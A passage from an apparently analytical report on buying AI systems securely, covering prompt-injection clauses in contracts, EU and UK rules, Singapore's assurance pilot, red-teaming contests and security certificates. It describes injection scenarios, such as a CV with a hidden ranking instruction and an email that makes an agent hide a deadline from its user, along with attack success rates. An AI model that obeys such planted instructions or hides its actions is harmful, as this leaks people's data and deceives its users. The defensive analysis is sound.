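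A buyer could also require a minimum score on a prompt injection test, such as 99% of attacks blocked. The clause would need to name the set of attacks, the model version and the chatbot's settings, or the supplier could choose an easy test. Even then, the Google DeepMind experiments showed that new attacks can quickly defeat a model that had looked robust, so the score is more useful as a trigger for action than as a guarantee of security. If it drops after an update, the buyer can switch off the email tool that day, and the contract should let the buyer leave with a refund if the supplier doesn't restore the score within a month.

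## European Union law on duties along the supply chain

Three European Union laws give security duties to companies in an AI supply chain. A seller's standard terms can't remove most of those duties, so a buyer too small to negotiate may still get some protection. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products, which now include software.

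A recruitment tool shows how the duties divide. A model provider sells access to a general model. A software company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a retailer uses the tool to choose shop staff. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to rank it first, as in David C's example. In a worse version, the tool can also send email, and the hidden text makes it forward the other applicants' files to a stranger.

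In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers did this because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general models (Articles 53 and 55) | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
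| AI Act, recruitment tools and other listed uses (Articles 15, 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, all other product rules | 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |

Companies shouldn't count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear.

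### What the AI Act requires of each company

Article 53 requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's permitted uses, its architecture, how much text it accepts and where its training data came from. The list omits the results of attack tests, which model providers should hand over under CoSAI's framework. The software company will therefore learn how long a CV the model can read, but perhaps not how often it will follow an instruction hidden in the CV. A provider ought to include that weakness among the limitations it has to describe.

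Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models by attacking them, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the computers they run on. The tests are meant to find dangers to society at large, so the retailer would learn little from them about doctored CVs. Article 55 would probably not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

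The software company has the most demanding duty. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its outputs or behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but a doctored CV is clearly an attempt to change the output. The security measures must be "appropriate" to the risk, a word as vague as "good industry practice" in a contract, and the standards that should explain it are late. Since nobody can rule out prompt injection, the sensible reading is that the company must take proper precautions, such as keeping the email tool away from the part of the system that reads CVs.

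The retailer, as the deployer, has lighter duties. Article 26 requires it to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, stop using it if it becomes dangerous, and report serious incidents, first to the supplier. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them. Six months may be too short for investigating a slow attack like the one on Salesloft.

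The supplier writes the instructions, so it partly decides what the retailer must do. It could lawfully instruct the retailer to have someone check every CV for hidden text, but this would be nearly useless because retailers buy the tool to avoid reading every CV. Buyers should read the instructions before signing, because the instructions are effectively part of the contract.

Articles 15, 25 and 26 would not cover the HR chatbot, because answering questions about payslips isn't a high-risk use. The Act classifies systems mainly by the decisions they influence, so it requires a tool that shortlists applicants for shop assistant jobs to withstand attack, but not a chatbot that can open the whole company's pay file. Data protection law still requires the company to keep that file secure.

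### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under the Act, the company that puts a system on the market is its provider and has most of the duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the amended text of the rule, makes a buyer the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The text expressly allows a contract to allocate the duties differently only in the first case.

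A modification is substantial if the supplier didn't foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking entry-level applicants. Schnurr considers the first change in the table probably substantial and leaves the others open. The table's answers for the others follow the most natural reading of the definition.

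| Change | Who makes it | Does the retailer become the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also ranks staff for promotion, using attendance records, and analyses applicants' videos | Retailer | Very likely |
| It ranks applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Arguably, as the supplier assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| It learns from the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Not if the supplier planned for this |
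| It uses new scoring weights and a lower cut-off, set in the supplier's own menu | Retailer | Probably not |
| It runs on a newer model | Supplier | No, but the supplier may have to assess it again |

How freely the retailer can change the tool depends on how broadly the supplier described it. If the description is narrow, even a modest change makes the retailer responsible for the whole set of duties, including those in Article 15. The retailer would then have to assess the tool itself, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for recruitment tools, and vouch for the security of a model it can't inspect. Before signing, the retailer should ask which changes the supplier's assessment covers.

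Under the third way of becoming a provider, a company that uses a general assistant to build its own CV filter becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never bought a recruitment tool. The answer is less clear if HR staff only ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for provider status would turn many ordinary users into providers. But a high threshold would let a company avoid the rules by having its staff use a chatbot to do what a regulated tool does. The better test is whether the assistant's comparisons regularly determine who gets an interview.

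AI agents make this harder because an agent may start sorting job applications as part of a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment. Schnurr finds the rule badly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. But the organisation chose to give the agent access to the applications, and regulators could reasonably treat that choice as the moment it took responsibility.

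When a buyer becomes the provider, the original supplier no longer has that role but must help the buyer. Since the Omnibus, the Act specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The supplier does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. This is fair to the seller of a general assistant, which shouldn't have to support every use a customer invents. But a single sentence in the standard terms is probably enough to remove the duty, and a buyer that overlooks it will have all the duties of a provider and no right to the supplier's help.

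A different rule applies to retraining the model. NTIA considers a company that fine-tunes a model to be a developer, while CoSAI leaves the original provider accountable. The Commission's guidelines fall in between. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Even then, its duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. A software company that fine-tunes a model on old job applications will use a tiny fraction of that computing power, so it will not become the model's provider. The threshold is easy to measure but has little to do with security, since a small amount of retraining can change how readily a model obeys hidden instructions. The software company still has to meet Article 15 for the finished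 tool, so this weakness in the threshold matters less for high-risk systems than for others.

### Written agreements with suppliers

The software company can't meet Article 15 without help from the companies whose components it uses. Article 25 therefore requires it and each of those suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list of components. It also made breaches of this duty, and of the original supplier's duty to help, subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that members of the European Parliament were pushing for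 both changes.

Under Article 25, a model provider that refuses to sign the agreement breaks the law too, so a customer paying $10,000 a year has an argument it lacked before. This solves a problem with the US government's draft clause, which would have made a contractor answer for its model provider without giving it any leverage over that provider. However, the agreement doesn't have to cover financial liability and, like the EU's model clauses for public buyers, can leave a cap of 12 months' fees in place.

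The rule fits some supply chains badly. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that many companies get their model through a cloud platform and have no contract with the company that trained it. An agent may also use a search engine, and the search company won't know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Search engines are free to use but rarely open source, so the Act's exemption for free and open-source components doesn't clearly cover them.

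But the exemption would cover much of the software in the MCP dispute, including Anthropic's development kits. General-purpose models don't qualify for it even if they are open source. The new penalty applies to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention companies that supply only data or a search service, so it is uncertain whether they can be fined.

Schnurr worries that suppliers who find these duties unclear will refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems, including medical ones. The concern is reasonable, although large suppliers would benefit from narrow duties, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or advised on the research project. The Commission's AI Office could reduce the concern by publishing the voluntary model terms that the Act allows it to write.

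### Tools already on the market

The Act exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before the requirements apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the exemption applies by type and model. If the software company sells its recruitment tool to one customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to others without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

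For software that changes every few weeks, the exemption may not last long. But it gives suppliers a reason to prefer small patches over a thorough redesign to contain prompt injection, because the redesign could count as a significant change and bring in every other duty at once. The retailer should ask whether its supplier is relying on the exemption, since a tool bought in 2028 may not meet the Act's requirements.

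Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and thinks the Omnibus mostly delayed the requirements without fixing the problem. Whichever objection is right, the delay does little for security. Attackers can already put hidden instructions in CVs, and the companies most willing to prepare early still don't have standards to prepare for.

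### The Cyber Resilience Act and online services

The Cyber Resilience Act gives most duties to manufacturers, the companies that sell a product under their own name. They must design the product securely, fix its weaknesses while they support it, and supply security updates. Apart from the reporting rules, these duties start in December 2027.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any weakness in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and it must inform affected users. Before then, companies disclosed weaknesses mainly through voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

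This might not have helped in either of the workplace breaches of 2025. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the Copilot flaw, so it would have had nothing to report. Drift was an online service, and the Act covers online services only in part. It applies to software that customers install, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work. If recruiters install the software company's app, the Act covers the app and the servers behind it. If they open the same tool in a web browser, it probably isn't a product under the Act. Even with the app, it is uncertain whether the Act covers the model, because another company designed it and runs it for thousands of customers. The NIS2 Directive, a separate law on network security, covers many online suppliers, but it regulates companies rather than individual products.

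The distinction also affects how suppliers comply with the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This rule can apply to the installed version of the recruitment tool but not to the browser version, whose supplier has to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

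ComplexDiscovery (2026) reported that six days before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA hadn't published the web address of the platform for filing reports. Companies would have to fill in a form by hand, and ENISA warned that its 72-hour counter might show a report as late before the 72 hours were up. ComplexDiscovery also noted that the article on penalties doesn't take effect until 11 December 2027. If that reading is right, companies must report for 15 months before the Act's fines apply. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty began on time.

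### Compensation for people, not companies

The Product Liability Directive covers software whether customers install it or use it online. A manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it was careful. Senator Hawley wants to apply a similar principle to AI companies. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An earlier Reed Smith summary notes that a missing security update can make a product defective, and that companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability. The manufacturer owes the same compensation even if an attacker contributed to the harm.

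The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain harms, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. An applicant who lost a job to the doctored CV has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. It doesn't cover a leak of the applicant's file either, unless the leak causes medically recognised psychological harm, though data protection law may provide a separate claim. The directive would be far more useful to someone injured by a hacked medical device.

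Companies can't claim under the directive, so the employer in the payroll example would still depend on its contract, and Hugging Face would have had no claim. Contracts also decide much of what happens between builders. If the software company compensates a person injured because of a fault in the model, the cap in the model provider's terms may still limit what the company can recover from the provider.

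The directive makes it easier for people who can claim to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. Prompt injection is too well known for that defence to work in general, although a company might try it for a new type of attack. Finland doesn't allow the defence.

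By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed national laws to implement the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in the remaining five. Until a country passes its own law, people there generally can't sue a company under the directive.

### Britain's voluntary code

The UK government issued advice instead of legislation. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles and the roles each one mainly applies to. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control access to the data it uses. The code also covers end users and other affected people, who mostly receive information and support.

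In the recruitment example, the model provider and the software company are developers, and the retailer is at least a data custodian. The code is broader than Article 15 because it also applies to systems that aren't high-risk, such as the HR chatbot. It also requires system operators to tell users before updating a model, which the three EU laws leave to the contract for most products.

The roles are not exact. If the software company hosts the recruitment tool, it and the retailer could each claim that the other is the system operator. Many principles also apply to developers and system operators together, which leaves the same uncertainty about who is responsible as the table in Singapore's 2025 paper does. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party would have helped.

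ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and, in December 2025, a European standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that the specification expanded the 13 principles into 72 items that a company can track, across five stages from design to end of life. These items make compliance much easier to check than the code does. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the government would soon update the code to match.

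ETSI's standard is a European standard, but that doesn't make it part of EU law. A supplier is presumed to comply with the AI Act only if it meets standards that the EU has formally adopted for the Act, and the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those. A recruitment tool could therefore meet all of ETSI's requirements and still need separate evidence for Article 15.

Suppliers can ignore the British code without penalty, and it gives victims no right to compensation. It is hard to tell how many suppliers do ignore it, because evidence of uptake is thin. DSIT's *Government response on cyber security for AI* reports 123 responses to the 2024 consultation on the plan, mostly from organisations. *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides by the country's National Cyber Security Centre, presents the code as something that both security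 specialists and the AI industry can support. Neither source shows how many companies follow it. ETSI's decision to adopt the code is better evidence of its quality than of its uptake by suppliers.

A retailer can write the ETSI standard into its contract without waiting for wider adoption. It can also specify which company is the system operator and ask for evidence on the items that matter most to it, starting with the tests for hidden instructions.

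## Shared testing: Singapore's assurance pilot and public red-teaming competitions

When a retailer asks whether its recruitment tool resists hidden instructions, the supplier may well send the model provider's test results. The provider tests with invented documents and simulated tools, which lets it compare models under the same conditions. It has never seen the supplier's system prompt, the retailer's settings or the mailbox the tool can send from.

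The HR chatbot has the same problem. A model that ignores 99% of hidden instructions can still leak the pay file if the chatbot can open it, while even an easily tricked model can't leak the file without access. A test of the finished chatbot would catch this. But it would cover only one set-up at one time, and a clean result may only mean that the testers didn't think of an attack that works. If an attack does work, the testers may not know whether a better model would have stopped it.

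| Buyer's question | Test of the model alone | Test of the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model easier to fool than its rivals? | Yes, it can answer this if all of them faced the same attacks | No, because the testers attacked only one |
| Can a hidden instruction send the pay file out? | No | Yes, for the attacks that the testers tried |
| Does the approval step for email work? | No | Yes |
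| Will the next product on the same model be safe? | Only in part | No |

Buyers therefore need both kinds of test, and few can pay for either on their own. Singapore has organised shared tests of finished applications, and Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which many people attack several companies' models at once.

### The pilot in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and released the results on 29 May. The pilot paired 17 organisations that deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation launched Global AI Assurance*. The foundation counted more than 100 participants from nine geographies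 and ten industries.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report, gives two reasons why a good model doesn't guarantee a good application. An application has to suit a particular organisation, industry and culture, and it connects the model to existing data and systems, each of which can fail. The pilot therefore required testers to examine the application itself, which had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles material such as images) and be live or about to go live. The testers had to come from a different organisation than the one that built or deployed the application. They assessed its technical behaviour, not whether the company followed the right procedures.

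The HR chatbot could have entered under these rules. An outside tester would have asked it questions, planted text in the wiki and watched what it did with its email tool. The tester would not have audited who approves changes to the wiki, because that is a procedure, so the buyer would still have to check it.

The foundation illustrates the role of context by comparing a healthcare application, which can tolerate very few invented answers, with an internal helpdesk, which can tolerate more. The comparison makes sense for accuracy but could mislead a buyer about security. An employee who gets a wrong answer about a laptop will probably just ask again, but the same helpdesk may have access to everyone's salary details. A buyer should base the depth of security testing on what the application can access, even if its wrong answers do little harm.

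The main lessons were about the need for human experts. Risks depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, so IMDA recommends involving subject experts throughout an application's life, TechNode Global reports. IMDA and the foundation also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board. Designing a test for the chatbot, for example, takes both someone in payroll who knows which folder holds the pay file and a red teamer who knows how to hide an instruction. Relying on experts makes testing expensive, and a company that pays $96,000 a year for a chatbot may not want to spend a large share of that again on them.

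The pilot is weak evidence that outside testing prevents attacks. It had no comparison group, and the seventeen organisations that agreed to let outsiders test their products are probably more careful than most. Its more modest aims were to develop common testing practice, guide developers of testing tools, and help create a market for outside testing.

The pilot led to two things that other companies can use. IMDA's Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines for safety testing applications built on language models. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, continues to pair companies with testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, listed it as ongoing in May 2026. The sandbox's case studies now include recruitment, healthcare, education, law and finance, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore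 AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, sees these projects as a move from abstract model risks towards watching how systems behave in use.

The retailer with the recruitment tool could use a recruitment case to learn which tests to ask for, but not to infer that its own tool would pass them.

### Two contests against AI agents

Gray Swan's contests offer prize money to anyone who can make an AI agent break its rules in a simulated setting. The larger of the two contests with detailed published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 44 scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal the records of someone other than the current user. An AI judge assessed each success, and the British and American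 AI institutes supplied human experts for appeals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer contest that dealt only with indirect prompt injection and set a harder task. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message has to make the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked the action and a language model judged the answer.

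| | 2025 contest | Newer contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The newer contest used different models and required concealment, while the older one also let attackers talk to the agent directly. Because of these differences, the similar success rates don't mean that models had failed to improve.

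Contestants broke every model in both contests, but some models were much more resistant than others. In the newer contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and the way a company trains it matter more. Contestants also kept finding successful attacks on each model at a roughly steady rate, so they had not exhausted the weaknesses of even the strongest ones.

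Many attacks worked on models other than the one they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

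The 2025 contest found the same imbalance, and also that models from one company tend to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over from one model to another. A buyer that uses a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it may expect, especially if both come from the same provider.

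### What a buyer can expect from a score

The scores are most useful for choosing between models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the newer contest, thinks such comparisons can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt (CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). The gap between models has since become very wide. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that gives each attacker 15 tries. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

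Suppose 50 strangers a year each make 15 attempts on the HR chatbot, and their attempts are as effective as the tracker's attacks. The company should expect about one success if the chatbot runs on the Google model and about 47 if it runs on the Nvidia one. Choosing the better model is clearly worth it, but one success is enough to lose the pay file.

A buyer can't directly compare percentages from different tests, because testers count differently. In the newer contest, participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The success rate also depends on the number of tries, but it can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. In figures Schneier published in July (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026), a single attempt on OpenAI's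 GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If each of 15 attempts had the same independent chance, an attacker would get through about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. Some scenarios are probably much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed ten times is likely to fail again.

Different ways of judging whether an attack succeeded also give different results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs according to a language model, but 15.4% according to a simpler automatic rule. A contract that sets a minimum score should therefore specify the judging method as well as the attacks.

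The newer contest was harder on the models than real use in some ways and easier in others. Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a stranger writing to a company usually lacks. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their protective filters, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. These conditions should make the scores worse than what a buyer would experience. But attackers got only one message per attempt and couldn't build up a deception over several steps, so the scores are not a worst case.

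Some tests leave the defences on, which is closer to what a buyer runs. The *LLMail-Inject* (2025) contest collected 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants on a simulated email assistant with several kinds of defence in place. But *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences that had tested well in their original setting generalised poorly to others, so a filter's good score in an email test is a poor guide to how it will handle wiki pages.

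A low attack score can also hide a loss of usefulness. *INFUSE* found that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, completed 77.5% of its tasks normally and 62.6% when the material contained an injection. An attacker can therefore disrupt the HR chatbot without hijacking it. Safety training can also reduce usefulness. Reflection AI reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it made an intermediate version of its Beam model refuse more harmful requests but also answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones, though a later stage of training recovered most of that loss. A buyer should ask for measures of both attack resistance and usefulness.

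### When governments test together

Government AI institutes have tried to agree on how to test agents, so that results from one country are meaningful in another. Their international network published its third joint exercise, the first on agents, on 17 July 2025. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. They tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

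Agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the tests in English, and the best result in any language was about 57%, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or type of risk, so a company whose staff write in several languages can't assume that a test in English covers the others. Agents also passed less often than models had in earlier conversational tests, but the dataset was small and the tasks were different, so the size of that gap means little.

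The exercise's most useful finding was that an agent can pass a safety test because it lacks ability. An agent that recognises a trick and refuses to leak a customer's file passes, but so may an agent that misunderstood the task and never found the file. The institutes concluded that human reviewers should record more than pass or fail, including whether the agent's reasoning was consistent and whether it made things up, to separate a lack of safety from a lack of ability. This matters when a buyer upgrades, because a more capable model will find the file and fail tests that the old one passed only through lack of ability.

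Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says the aim is to start building a common approach to multilingual testing. The published findings call the best performer only "Model A", so they don't help a buyer choose. Governments have a reason to hide the names, because companies may cooperate more readily if a poor result won't embarrass them. The institutes could still help buyers by publishing which of their test methods gave consistent results across countries, so that private testers could adopt those.

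### Who pays and who sees the attacks

The companies whose models Gray Swan tests also pay for much of the testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 contest with the UK institute. Anthropic proposed the newer contest and made suggestions on its design, and Anthropic's models did best in it. Meta helped develop the scenarios. The latest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

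There are still good reasons to trust the rankings. Contestants in the newer contest saw the models under random names, so they couldn't favour any of them, and code checked most of the harmful actions. Gray Swan says it funds its public tracker itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection. Sponsors are more likely to influence what the contests leave out. They have little reason to pay for a test of how their standard settings perform when a small company uses them, which is what most buyers would want to know.

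Buyers also see the least of the results. Gray Swan gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it gave the British and American institutes everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that don't work on any of the closed models. Secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of working attacks would help criminals first. But it meant that the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, which are the most likely to work on other companies' models, went to Anthropic and two governments and not to the companies with the weakest models.

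A better arrangement would let the institutes pass such attacks privately to every affected provider, as security researchers do with ordinary software flaws. Gray Swan will run its full set of attacks on request, which gives application developers one other option. It also runs private contests for the AI companies, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models with their safeguards turned off. A large buyer could ask a provider for a summary of those results under a separate confidentiality agreement.

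### Training for the test

AI companies train on attacks from these programmes. Reflection's report on Beam lists material from Gray Swan, including prompt injection tasks, among the model's safety training data. Gray Swan also tests Beam, and Reflection is a sponsor of its latest contest. Training on real attacks is good, and a company that ignored them would be negligent. But a model that has practised on one firm's attacks will probably do better on that firm's next test than against an unfamiliar attacker who uses different methods, so its score may overstate its security.

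To address this, Zou and colleagues planned to keep their ranking private and refresh it through new contests, and Dziemian and colleagues promised quarterly updates with new scenarios. New scenarios help only if the attacks are new too. In the retraining experiment by the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers, the model retrained with the tool that found more attacks ended up weaker, perhaps because many of those attacks used the same trick. If a supplier says it has tested against thousands of attacks, the buyer should ask how many different kinds there were, and whether any came from a tester whose data the model hadn't trained on.

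Finding such testers may get harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because agents take far more technical skill to fool than chatbots did. One of the best contestants in the early competitions was a lawyer from Melbourne. Automated attackers, like the cooperating agents in Google DeepMind's experiments, will have to do more of the testing.

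### How long a result lasts

Changing models can make a chatbot more or less vulnerable to attack. In the July figures that Schneier published, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's strongest GPT-5.6 variant, Sol, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, at 20.0% against 20.8%, but the Luna variant scored 43.9%. If a supplier had moved a buyer's chatbot from GPT-5.5 to Luna, the attack success rate would have more than doubled. Smaller models aren't always more vulnerable. *INFUSE* found GPT-5 easier to compromise than GPT-5-Nano, at 26.3% against 8.4%. The company name isn't a reliable guide for long either, since Google's model came last in one contest and its successors led the December tracker.

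Test results also become outdated when the model stays the same, because attackers learn and a score only measures how the model did against the attacks of the time. Dziemian and colleagues point out that recent attacks have broken defences once reported to have had no successful attacks against them.

So a buyer needs a test it can easily repeat. For the HR chatbot, the company could keep 30 hidden instructions of different kinds, run them whenever the supplier announces a new model, and replace some of them each time. Thirty is too few to show that the model is safe. If none of the 30 succeeds, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be almost 10%, and it would take about 300 attempts without a success to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%. A single attempt also proves little about an attack, since many of the contest's successful attacks failed when the researchers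 repeated them on the same model.

The same 30 instructions can check the approval step much more reliably. Ordinary code either holds an outgoing email until a person approves it or lets it through, so if even one test message leaves the company without approval, the supplier has a definite fault to fix.

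## Independent assurance: certificates, insurers and resident evaluators

A buyer can test how its chatbot behaves by planting 30 hidden instructions in its own wiki, but it can't see how the developer stores access tokens or who can change the developer's code. An outside auditor can get the developer's permission to check these things, and one audit serves every customer. If an audit costs $50,000 and the developer has 100 customers, each customer's share is $500, far less than the cost of its own audit.

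A favourable independent assessment is useful only if a careless builder would find it harder to obtain than a careful one. Zscaler learned almost nothing from the security questionnaire that Salesloft passed. Auditors, insurers, and evaluators who work inside the AI companies all offer stronger assurance than a questionnaire, but they examine very different things.

### What four certificates cover

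SOC 2, the auditor's report that CoSAI wants from cloud platforms, follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria apply to any online service and don't deal with prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, launched in October 2025, uses the same catalogue of controls as the alliance's Agent 3SRM. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, wrote AIUC-1 for AI agents.

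| Scheme | Who judges | What they check | Does anyone attack the system? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Whether the company's stated controls worked, usually over three to 12 months | Not necessarily, though a company can list penetration tests among its controls | It covers a past period, so most companies renew it yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company runs a proper system for managing AI | No | Three years, with a check each year |
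| STAR for AI | The company itself at the first level; a certification body as well at the second | Answers to a questionnaire, plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the second level | No | Depends on the level |
| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor, with outside testers | The agent's defences, and the company's policies | Yes, at least every three months | One year |

Only AIUC-1 requires a test attack on the system for certification. Reviews for the other three certificates can still find serious weaknesses. For example, a good review of access controls might have found the opening in Salesloft's code account, though no review of policies would have found the Copilot flaw.

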